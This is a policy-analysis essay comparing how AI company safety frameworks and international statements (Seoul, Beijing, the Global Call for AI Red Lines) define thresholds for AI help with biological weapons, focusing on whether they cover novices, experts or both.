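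The companies also differ on help to experts who work with known agents, one of the two combinations missing from Anterola and colleagues' scheme. Meta's second outcome includes a skilled, well-resourced group that uses AI to obtain and scale up a high-impact agent, or to make a medium-impact agent as dangerous as a high-impact one. Microsoft rates some help to experts with known threats as "Medium", below its two upper levels. OpenAI and Anthropic have no threshold for such help. If a model made experts much more reliable at producing a known pathogen without helping novices, Meta might stop development if it found no adequate mitigation, but the model would cross neither of OpenAI's thresholds.

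A company with several levels also has to decide which of them is the "intolerable" one. OpenAI will not release a model at its High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and it will stop developing a model at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Either level could be the threshold that the company promised to set in Seoul. If it is the High level, OpenAI's strongest promise covers novices making known agents as well as experts. If it is only the Critical level, the promise covers experts making novel agents, and systems that work by themselves.

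### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's first framework graded risk as low, medium, high or critical, and the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. METR notes that OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini as medium because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. Under that framework, OpenAI therefore recognised that its models could help experts with known agents and considered this acceptable.

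The second version, of 15 April 2025, has only the High and Critical thresholds. High capabilities significantly increase existing dangers, while Critical capabilities create an unprecedented kind of danger. For biology, OpenAI expects the High level to make attacks with known agents by non-state actors more likely and more frequent. It expects the Critical level to spread the ability to create something as severe as the most dangerous agents on the US government's list, which could kill millions. OpenAI associates novices mainly with two terms in the formula for expected harm, the number of attempts and their chance of success, and experts mainly with a third, the harm from each success.

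OpenAI's framework defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, not a complete beginner. Fortune (2025) described a less skilled group, people with little to no scientific expertise, when it reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level. OpenAI called the concern "novice uplift".

OpenAI's Critical level can also apply when the user is not an expert. A model reaches it either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or, when connected to tools and equipment, by completing the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Regulated agents already exist, and the second condition requires no skilled user, so a person without any training who used such a system to obtain a known pathogen would fall under the Critical level and not the lower one. This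 partly addresses what the Beijing scientists left uncertain with "design", since it doesn't matter whether the person or the machine does the work.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that it is unclear whether the lower threshold, High, means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the invented example, AI allows nine more novices in every thousand to succeed. That is 0.9%, which is ninety times the smaller figure and about a hundredth of the larger one. Unlike the Beijing sentence, OpenAI's threshold specifies the user and the baseline. "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" calls for comparing novices with and without the model, but it leaves OpenAI to judge how large the gain must be.

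In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. It divides CBRN risk into three tiers. Tier 2 has the same wording as the High level, and Tier 3 has the same wording as the Critical level. Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than a search engine, as well as models that provide "minor uplift" or lower barriers to experts. The new document therefore keeps the distinction between novices and experts, but it considers smaller harms. The 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document covers the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. OpenAI keeps both documents in force and explains that they may use different definitions.

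In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the original thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The immediate causes were in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach of the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the old labels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, as Critical. Its latest wording on biology appears to be that of May 2026.

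CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released the model, rated at the company's highest level, to a small group of vetted customers and planned to admit more. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level only until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so the rating doesn't rule out a release. If OpenAI did the same in biology, it could offer vetted researchers a model able to help experts develop novel threats and still consider itself to be following its framework.

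### Anthropic's change from users to weapons

Until 2026 Anthropic defined its two thresholds mainly by who received the help. The lower one, CBRN-3, concerned people with a basic background in science or engineering. METR's March 2025 edition quotes the test for CBRN-3, in which Anthropic would compare what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic would assume that the attackers had money and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. The upper threshold, CBRN-4, concerned state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams.

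Anthropic's (2026) history of its policy describes version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, as a complete rewrite. The threshold headings now describe the weapon, as "non-novel" (CB-1) or "novel" (CB-2) chemical or biological weapons production. This division must date from February, because Anthropic's published notes on versions 3.1 and 3.2 record no change to these thresholds, and those on version 3.3 describe a revision of the novel one.

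Despite the headings, the thresholds still specify who receives the help. CB-1 concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the two thresholds, describes the idea behind CB-1 as whether a model can help non-experts produce weapons that others have already developed. CB-2 concerns a "well-resourced team", which a footnote illustrates with a programme that has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Anthropic chose this team as a realistic example of the people who might attempt such an attack.

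CB-2 concerns the expertise the team lacks. Anthropic considers a model to have crossed the line if the team could use it to design, test and release a new agent without recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have needed. The harm must be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. The test is whether the model can replace the specialist, rather than a ratio or a difference in the chance of success. This avoids choosing between the tenfold and the ten-point gain in the first section's example, though someone still has to judge when a model has replaced a specialist.

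Anthropic adopted that definition only in May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to the company's documents, notes that the earlier definition was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic presented the revision as a clarification, but on a plain reading it also makes the threshold harder to meet, because a model could halve a team's workload without being able to replace a leading specialist.

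Anthropic's upper threshold has moved down from state programmes to teams that could exist outside a government. This brings it closer to what most people mean by expert uplift, and brings Anthropic's pair of thresholds closer to OpenAI's. But the upper threshold no longer covers experts who work with known agents. A model could reach CBRN-4 by "substantially accelerating existing processes", with no new weapon involved, whereas CB-2 requires novelty. If a model greatly accelerated a skilled team's production of a known pathogen, CB-1 would not apply by its terms, because the team has more than a basic background, and CB-2 would not apply because the agent is not novel. The headings and definitions also no longer cover nuclear and radiological weapons, although a separate threshold on automated research mentions weapons development in general.

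CB-1's focus on novices may matter less in practice. A model that speeds up experts will often help novices too. Once a model has crossed CB-1, Anthropic recommends that its developer show convincingly that the model does not make a catastrophe much more likely at the hands of "individual users and relatively small teams". That phrase sets no limit on skill, so the safeguards have to work against small groups of experts as well as novices.

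Comparing companies by the headings alone would now be misleading. The "non-novel" threshold covers novices, not everyone who works with known agents, and the "novel" threshold requires a team with money, so it doesn't directly cover everyone who makes something new. A novice who obtained a new pathogen from an AI system would still count indirectly toward the "novel" threshold, because a well-resourced team could presumably do the same with that system.

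### One model under two frameworks

Suppose a new model can coach people through growing a known pathogen about as well as a good laboratory supervisor can. Specialists learn nothing from it, and their chance of making a weapon stays at 20%. A biology graduate's chance of growing the pathogen rises from 1 in 1,000 with 2021 tools to 1 in 100 with the model. The model does not help with spreading the pathogen.

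Under OpenAI's thresholds, the graduate counts as a novice, the agent is known and the baseline is the right one. OpenAI must then decide whether a gain of nine successes per thousand attempts is "meaningful" and whether the model "enables" novices to create the threat, given that 99 out of 100 still fail. If it decides both are true, the model is at the High level. OpenAI can then keep developing the model, but must protect it from theft and build safeguards against misuse before release. The model cannot be at the Critical level, because it gives experts no gain and does not run a laboratory by itself.

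Microsoft would call the same graduate a "medium-skilled actor". Its High level requires meaningful uplift to such a person's ability to develop and deliver a known threat, while OpenAI's level requires only that the novice can create one. Because the model does not help with delivery, Microsoft could conclude, on a strict reading, that it does not reach High, although it reaches OpenAI's level. Microsoft's lower levels don't fit well either, because "Medium" is about experts and "Low" is about models that provide only public information.

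If an improved version also helped with delivery, and its coaching worked for people with no scientific education, OpenAI would still rate it High. OpenAI's definition of a novice starts at a basic background, and a model that can help people below that line can presumably help those above it. Microsoft would rate the model Critical, the highest of its four levels, if it significantly lowered the barriers to a low-skilled actor developing and delivering a known threat. Microsoft gives the same rating to a model that helps experts develop a highly dangerous novel threat.

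So the original model may be at a higher level on OpenAI's scale than on Microsoft's, and the improved one is at the top of Microsoft's scale and on the lower of OpenAI's two levels. Both companies named novices and known agents, and both have done what they promised in Seoul. The classifications differ because of one extra verb and because the companies draw the line between people with a little training and people with none in different places.

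### The case for letting companies decide

The signatories justified setting their own thresholds by citing "the evolving state of the science", and later events partly support them. Anthropic has since had to correct its thresholds. In October 2024 it stopped treating an early form of autonomous self-replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, because it no longer thought the capability required them at the level it had set. It revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, after three months. If governments had fixed the 2024 thresholds in a treaty, they would have had to persuade every party to reopen it before making such changes.

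Delegation also lets companies learn from each other, and paragraph V commits them to take account of emerging best practice. OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that its new internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which risks to track. This may help to explain why five of the seven companies set thresholds for both novices and experts, although the Commitments did not require it.

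Supporters can add that the companies must publish their frameworks, give examples of intolerable situations, and announce and explain any changes. METR can compare the companies' thresholds only because they are public, which also lets anyone see that OpenAI and Anthropic have no threshold for helping experts with known agents. Outsiders can check much less when an international text is vague.

This argument is weaker for biology than for most other risks. Paragraph VII exempts companies from publishing information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under the same paragraph, companies should share the more detailed information with governments or other trusted bodies. Explaining exactly which laboratory steps a model can teach would help the people the company wants to stop, so companies have good reason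 to keep part of their evidence private. The public can then read the threshold but can't check how the company applied it.

Tech Monitor pointed out at the time of the summit that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. All twenty organisations promised to respect limits on severe risk, but those limits could be different for each one, and some signatories have not written theirs down. No one outside a company has the final say on whether it has kept its promise. Each signatory sets its own threshold, measures its own model against it and judges whether its safeguards are enough, with outside advice where it considers that appropriate.

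Companies can also change the terms as their models improve. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Many of the changes had nothing to do with biology, and some strengthened outside review. But Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 and also has to decide whether its models have reached it. The revision may well describe the danger more accurately, as Anthropic maintains, but outsiders have no independent standard for checking whether it does or is just more convenient for the company.

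The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It had described that commitment in its notes on the October 2024 version. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one company paused while the others continued, it says, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors do not.

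The two lists differ considerably on novel weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced, well-staffed groups could reliably bypass a model's safeguards or cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. It estimates that this would require security at roughly the fourth level of a RAND scale. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider set of uses, and to make policy recommendations on how to detect and respond to the most worrying threats.

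Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two cases. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that its leading competitors all have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model that crossed the threshold for novel biological weapons but not the one for automated research would trigger neither promise. Anthropic says it can also pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

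This is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, in which the signatories promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. That promise has no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. Anthropic could reply that the Commitments allow thresholds based on "other relevant risk factors", and that what competitors have already released is one of them. It could also cite the introduction, where the signatories reserve the right to change their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", provided they give public reasons. Paragraph IV is one of those eight, so a signatory may revise the promise to stop. The clause leaves out only the three general outcomes, which require companies to manage risks effectively, be accountable and be appropriately transparent.

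Newer legal rules limit this freedom a little. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. But neither specifies a level of user skill, so each company still chooses whether its thresholds cover novices, experts or both.

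## The Seoul Ministerial Statement: help to non-state actors

The Seoul text that mentions biological weapons is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which is separate from the commitments companies made the day before. Ministers from 27 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, India and South Korea, agreed to it on 22 May 2024, along with a representative of the European Union. China took part in that day's discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign.

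Both texts came out of the same summit and deal with thresholds, so they are easily confused. Only the companies promised to stop in the extreme case, and they mentioned no weapon. Biological and chemical weapons appear only in the ministers' statement. Citing "Seoul" as a ban on AI help with biological weapons therefore wrongly combines the companies' promise with the ministers' subject. The press encouraged the confusion. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* used "red lines" in its headline, a phrase the ministers never used, although the reporter added that their statement "lacked specificity".

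### The ministers' sentence

The ministers recognised that severe risks could arise if an AI model were able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors in advancing" the development, production, acquisition or use of biological or chemical weapons, or of their means of delivery.

| Element | Beijing scientists, March 2024 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| User | Actors | Non-state actors |
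| Activity | Design | Development, production, acquisition or use, and means of delivery |
| Agent | Weapons of mass destruction | Chemical or biological weapons, whether known or novel |
| Size of increase | "Substantially", with no baseline | "Meaningfully", with no baseline |
| What must follow | No development or deployment | Nothing yet, only a plan to identify thresholds |

The Beijing line and the ministers' statement differ most in the activities they cover. On a strict reading, the Beijing line does not cover a system that coaches a student through growing a known pathogen, because the student designs nothing. The ministers' list covers that help as production. It also covers help with acquiring a weapon that someone else made, which might take no scientific skill. The ministers joined the items with "or", so help with any one stage counts. Microsoft's two highest thresholds, by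 contrast, require help with both developing and delivering a threat.

The word "advancing" widens the sentence further, since a group can advance the production of a weapon without finishing it. In the earlier hypothetical, 99 in 100 novices still fail with the AI system's help, but many may get further than they would have alone. Progress is also easier to test than success, because researchers can measure how far people get on a harmless laboratory task but cannot let anyone complete a weapon.

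The ministers were clearer than the Beijing scientists about safeguards. They referred to measuring capabilities that could pose severe risks "in context and without appropriate mitigations". An assessor would therefore first consider what a model could help people do without safeguards, then whether the safeguards are adequate. A dangerous capability counts even if safeguards block it, which is doubtful under the Beijing wording.

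On the size of the increase, "meaningfully" leaves the same gap as "substantially".

The sentence also requires nothing of anyone, so it does not set a red line. The ministers wrote that severe risks "could be posed" by a "potential" capability, and that assessing risk "may involve" measuring it. They did not forbid anyone to build or release a model with that capability.

### Whether a non-state actor is a novice

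Some readers may take "non-state actors" to mean novices, because states employ weapons scientists and everyone else can look like an amateur. OpenAI's framework encourages this association, since the company expects models at its lower threshold, the one for novices, to make attacks by non-state actors more frequent.

But the phrase "non-state actors" describes whom people act for, not what they know. The ministers probably took it from non-proliferation language, since they also cite Security Council Resolution 1540, which uses the phrase to separate governments from everyone else.

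The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a non-state actor with trained staff. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, described it as the only group until then to have sought biological agents for large-scale killing, with impressive resources and dedicated personnel. The 1999 article *Aum Shinrikyo* reports that its members included doctors and nurses, and that it had a laboratory by 1990, which it later replaced with two others. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a 2025 paper mainly about another group, attributes "considerable wealth and scientific expertise" to Aum and counts ten failed attempts to use biological agents. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) reported that the attempts appear to have caused no casualties. The group did kill people in Tokyo with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin.

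Gupta and colleagues' trial of novices excluded anyone with a degree in a relevant life science, so Aum's doctors would presumably have been ineligible. They also worked with known agents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for trained people who want a known agent, but the ministers' sentence covers such people.

Aum's failure makes the word "expert" harder to apply. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) used insiders' accounts to examine the group's difficulties. When Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, presented the first edition, he said that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A person with a medical degree can lack that feel, and so be a novice at laboratory work despite having an expert's credentials.

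The Bulletin's explanation is instead some mixture of delusion, a short attention span, bungling and possible sabotage. Which account is right affects how the ministers' sentence would apply to a group like Aum. If its members mainly lacked practical judgement, an AI system that supplied some could have meaningfully assisted them, but if the leaders were the problem, the same system might have made little difference.

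Ten failures are also weak evidence of what a trained group can do without AI. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, like the invented expert's, and the attempts were independent, ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in nine. The attempts probably were not independent, since the same people kept making them, which weakens the evidence further. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the group's programme a key data point because there are so few cases. An assessor would therefore have very little evidence for setting a baseline for skilled non-state groups.

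A non-state actor can also be a single expert. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* counts only one successful bioterrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen, the 2001 anthrax letters. Investigators traced them to a US bioweapons researcher who had taken a sample from his own laboratory.

| User | Training | Non-state actor? |
|---|---|---|
| A student acting alone | Little | Yes |
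| Aum Shinrikyo | Doctors, nurses and other trained staff | Yes |
| The researcher blamed for the 2001 letters | Specialist | Yes |
| A scientist working in a state weapons programme | Specialist | No |

The last two people could have the same degree and work in similar laboratories. They differ in whether a government gave the orders, which can be hard to establish when a government pays or shelters an armed group.

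The phrase therefore excludes states, so the sentence would not cover a model's help to a government's weapons programme, however extensive. The ministers relied on the weapons conventions for states' own conduct. The UK government's summary replaced "non-state actors" with "malicious actors", which would include hostile governments, and shortened the list of activities to acquiring or using weapons. The notes to editors give the original wording.

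The Seoul sentence does not specify a skill level. It covers everyone outside government, and the activities it lists apply equally to novices and experts, so it is broader than the Beijing line. But it gives no baseline or scale for "meaningfully", so its tier is undefined for the same reason as the Beijing line's.

### The thresholds due in Paris

At the end of their statement, the ministers agreed to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities concerned. Their "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and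 countries would set those at which risks become severe. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told Computer Weekly that international agreement on such lines was "vital".

A shared threshold for biological weapons would have had to specify, at least in practice, whether it covered help to novices, experts or both, because testing how much a model helps people requires choosing whom to test.

The February 2025 summit in Paris produced a declaration with other priorities. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to safe, ethical, open and inclusive AI, with 61 signatories including India, China, France, Germany and the African Union. Governments do not seem to have set the shared thresholds, since seven months later the supporters of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* were still urging them to make AI providers "accountable to shared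 thresholds".

The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from the subject. The Week reported that India wanted to shift attention from frontier risks to economic and social development. The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) does not mention biological weapons, risk thresholds or red lines. On security, its endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also favoured wider access to AI for scientific research, without discussing which research might be dangerous.

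Eighty-seven countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the Delhi declaration. They included China, which had not signed in Seoul, and 25 of the 27 states that had, all but Nigeria and Türkiye. Those 25 had not necessarily dropped the plan for thresholds, since a text that 87 governments can accept will leave out a good deal. The Seoul ministers had also expected their AI safety institutes to share evaluation data and collaborate on testing guidelines, which does not depend on summit declarations. But the Delhi summit did not give companies or regulators an agreed limit on biological assistance.

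The subject was also not prominent at the G7, a group of large advanced economies, when France hosted it in 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the main AI topics were child safety, supply chain security, sharing information about incidents, and infrastructure. Sharing information about incidents could one day include attempts to misuse a model for weapons, but that would record help already given rather than set limits on such help.

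The United Nations discussed red lines in a different sense. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). IISD (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres listed red lines among his four priorities, with safety, capacity and transparency. The examples of red lines in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) concern children, sexual deepfakes, autonomous weapons and human control over decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* summarises meetings where participants discussed red lines as prohibitions or moratoriums on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights.

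CADE lists similar recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary: digital divides, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation. Guterres noted that the Dialogue is about civilian AI. Biological weapons could still have been on the agenda, because a group like Aum would use the same civilian models as everyone else.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027 and the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Pax Christi's *Governing AI in Geneva*. Both dates fall after the Global Call's deadline for an agreement, the end of 2026. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is only bilateral, but it includes China, the major AI power that stayed out of the ministers' statement. If the two governments do discuss AI help with biological weapons, the phrase "non-state actors" would suit both, since it restricts neither government's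 own programmes.

### Novices and experts in the International AI Safety Report

The ministers had more success with their promise to support further scientific reports on AI risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second full edition. Bengio, a signatory of the Beijing statement, chaired it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers. The report contains no policy recommendations.

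They write that researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly makes malicious people with existing expertise more efficient or enables people with little prior knowledge. Most of the precautions they describe concern novices. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

The trials behind this concern have had mixed results. In Anthropic's study, models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they used small samples, possibly unrepresentative participants and models that are now out of date.

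Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Such a model might give a student the kind of help a supervisor would, and it would give most of the specialists better answers than their own. But the study did not measure how much either group improves with the model's help, so it does not show which gains more.

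Better trials are hard to run. Researchers who studied real weapons work could break national security law or the weapons conventions, so they use harmless substitutes. Much of the relevant data is also secret, especially data on how states use AI, so the public knows least about state users, whom the ministers left out.

Experts may gain most from tools that the ministers' sentence does not clearly cover. The ministers wrote about frontier AI, which usually means the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues also discuss specialised tools trained on biological data, some of which can design new proteins or viruses. They cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Developers are now adding chat interfaces that let untrained people operate some of these tools. Bengio and colleagues consider the effect on risk unclear, particularly for novices compared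 with experts.

Bengio and colleagues briefly discuss red lines, which they list among the methods of reducing risk and define as specific boundaries expressed as capabilities, impacts or types of use. The Seoul ministers described a capability, the Beijing scientists described an impact on what people can do, and the Geneva participants described types of use. Bengio and colleagues also note that critics doubt whether governments can agree on red lines and enforce them.

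Their discussion of if-then commitments includes a more precise rule, which they offer only as an illustration. If a model can "meaningfully assist novices in creating and deploying CBRN weapons", the developer will strengthen security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. The Seoul ministers also wrote "meaningfully assist", but referred to "non-state actors" instead of "novices". A developer that followed the illustration literally would not have to act on a model that helped only trained people such as Aum's doctors.

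## The Global Call: an example that names no user

The Seoul ministers named two kinds of weapon and a class of user but did not prohibit anything. Sixteen months later, the Global Call for AI Red Lines demanded prohibitions, but its signed text does not mention weapons. The sentence about weapons on the Call's website is in a Q&A that the organisers wrote, below the signed text.

### What people signed

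The signed text of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has four short paragraphs. In the first, the signatories warn that AI could escalate several risks, listing "engineered pandemics" first. The second is about losing control of AI systems. In the third, they ask for "clear and verifiable red lines" that build on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that all providers of advanced AI are "accountable to shared thresholds". In the fourth, they set a deadline of the end of 2026. The wording was the same in February and July 2026 as at the launch.

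The Global Call comes closest to mentioning biological weapons with the phrase "engineered pandemics." The phrase does not cover weapons that don't spread between people, such as the anthrax in the 2001 letters. "Engineered" suggests a modified pathogen, and so an expert, but some people use the word for any deliberately started pandemic, which might take only a known virus. The phrase describes a disaster without indicating who would cause it. It also appears in a list with mass unemployment and widespread disinformation, and a signatory could worry about all of these without wanting a red line against each.

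If governments agreed on shared thresholds, they would need one for biology, but the signatories did not suggest where to set it. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, a news report on the launch, notes that the statement does not outline what the red lines should be. The reporter referred readers to an earlier scientists' statement for examples, but left its red line on weapons out of the summary.

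In the comments on the launch post for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, one organiser explained that they had deliberately left out the word "extinction" because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wanted the broadest and most influential coalition possible. Specifying which users AI must not help could have deterred signatories in the same way, though the organiser did not discuss that.

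The Call's signatories include Jennifer Doudna, who co-developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR, the geneticist George Church, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). IDAIS, by contrast, listed no signatory of the Beijing statement with a post in biology or chemistry. But the Call's signatories signed the general text, and the organisers warn that the questions and answers may not capture every signatory's views, so nobody can cite them in support of the weapons sentence.

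### The weapons example

The questions and answers in the Global Call's launch post include eight examples of red lines. They also state that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leaves their definition to scientists and diplomats. The sixth example is a ban on deploying any system that would "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

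The Global Call's example names no user, not even the "actors" of the Beijing sentence. It describes a system, which could be helping a student, a group like Aum or a defence ministry to develop weapons, so it includes states, unlike the Seoul ministers' sentence. The activity is development, which is wider than the Beijing scientists' "design". On a strict reading, development might not cover help with growing or stealing a known agent, because the ministers listed production, acquisition and use separately. In everyday English, though, developing a weapon includes making the first one. The agent could be known or novel.

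The example is unusual because it sets no minimum size for the increase. The Beijing scientists and the Seoul ministers excluded trivial help with the adverbs "substantially" and "meaningfully", but the Call's organisers used no such adverb. In the invented figures from the start, AI facilitates the work of both the novice and the expert, and it would do so even for an expert whose chance rose only from 20% to 20.1%. Read literally, the example covers any help to novices or experts, which makes it the broadest of the international texts.

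Nobody could enforce the example literally, because a model that summarises microbiology papers makes some weapons project slightly easier, and so does a search engine. A regulator would have to add a baseline and a minimum gain. The literal wording covers both novices and experts, but in any workable version, which of them is covered stays undefined until somebody sets those two values.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the executive director of CeSIA and one of the Call's lead organisers, seems not to have wanted the literal version either. A representative at the UN Security Council had said that AI must not make prohibited weapons easier to obtain or use. By late October 2025 Segerie had replied to a critic that this was not the red line the campaign had been advocating, and had conceded that some red lines are "pretty useless". The objection seems to apply to his own campaign's example, because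 making weapons easier to obtain is hard to distinguish from facilitating their development. He may have meant only that the campaign advocates no particular line on weapons.

The Global Call's weapons example would prohibit only deployment. The organisers appear to have chosen this word with some care, because the neighbouring examples are worded differently. Those would prohibit developing or deploying systems that replicate themselves without authorisation, and developing any system that people cannot shut down after losing control of it. The cyberattack example would prohibit only the "uncontrolled release" of dangerous agents. Under the weapons example, a company could build a model that facilitates weapons development and study it internally, which the Beijing scientists would not have allowed.

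The difference between "deployment" and "uncontrolled release" would matter most to experts. A company that gave a powerful hacking model only to vetted customers could argue that its release was controlled. If it gave vetted vaccine researchers a model that could also help design a pathogen, it could not make that defence under the weapons example. It could argue instead that the system does not facilitate weapons development if none of those researchers is developing a weapon. However, the organisers classed the example among red lines on AI behaviours, which they explained as "what the AI systems can do", and a model can do many things its customers never ask it to do.

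The organisers may have inherited the verb "facilitate". Six months before the launch, World Economic Forum (2025) had published a list of possible red lines with an item headed "No advising on weapons of mass destruction", under which AI systems must not "facilitate the development of WMDs". World Economic Forum (2025) also stressed that it was not advocating every line on the list as regulation. Since the phrase is likely to be second-hand, it is unwise to infer much from its lack of an adverb.

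### The revision of the examples

The organisers later rewrote some of the examples but left the wording of the weapons example unchanged. At launch, the cyberattack example was a single sentence about uncontrolled release. By 27 July 2026, the Global Call for AI Red Lines page listed three kinds of attack that the prohibition should include "at minimum". One is mass social engineering (deceiving people on a large scale to obtain their passwords), if AI makes it "accessible to novice actors". The other two are fully autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The organisers also added examples on children's safety and superhuman persuasion.

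The organisers made the change within the ten months after 22 September 2025, probably in 2026. The new passages closely follow a report on a meeting that one of the organising groups held in December 2025. Both include child-rights assessments before deployment, "cumulative" harms and similar wording about exploiting software flaws faster than defenders can respond. The report links to a European Commission announcement from 2026, so the group must have finished it that year. The organisers could have drafted the web page first and reused it in the report, but the meeting is more likely to be the source of both.

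The weapons example doesn't mention novices, though the organisers named them elsewhere. If this contrast shows anything, it shows that the example includes novices along with everyone else, because leaving out a limit on the user makes a rule wider. In a statute, a word's presence in one clause and absence from the next can be evidence of intent, but here the contrast is a poor reason to conclude that the example is not about novices.

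The contrast does show that by July 2026 the organisers considered skill relevant to defining a red line. Their cyber example combined one attack that becomes dangerous when beginners can carry it out with two that would be alarming whoever carried them out. A weapons example could have the same structure, with one clause for novices and known agents and another for experts and novel agents. But the novice clause in the cyber example doesn't measure how much AI helps, because "accessible to novice actors" describes the attack after AI has made it easier and leaves out how accessible it was before.

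The organisers may simply have left the weapons example unchanged because they expected specialists to replace it. Below the examples, they added a paragraph recommending that relevant experts and diplomats develop concrete proposals, and cited a March 2026 report in which the OPCW began to list ways of misusing AI for chemical weapons. The OPCW deals only with chemical weapons, and the organisers named no counterpart for biology.

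### Borrowing the companies' definitions

In the questions and answers, the organisers fill the gap partly by referring to company policies. They wrote that companies had already begun to put red lines on AI behaviours into practice, and named the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their example is OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks at its Critical level, which requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. They added that definitions of critical capabilities "would need to be harmonized and strengthened" between the companies.

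For biology, those three frameworks cover different users. OpenAI and Anthropic each have one threshold for novices and another for experts or well-resourced teams, while Google DeepMind's covers people with low to medium resources. If negotiators harmonised the frameworks by keeping only what all three cover, the red line would apply to helping people of modest means and training, and the thresholds for expert teams would disappear. If they kept everything that any of the three covers, the red line would include both tiers. The word "strengthened" favours the second approach, but it could equally mean keeping one tier and setting a lower limit within it.

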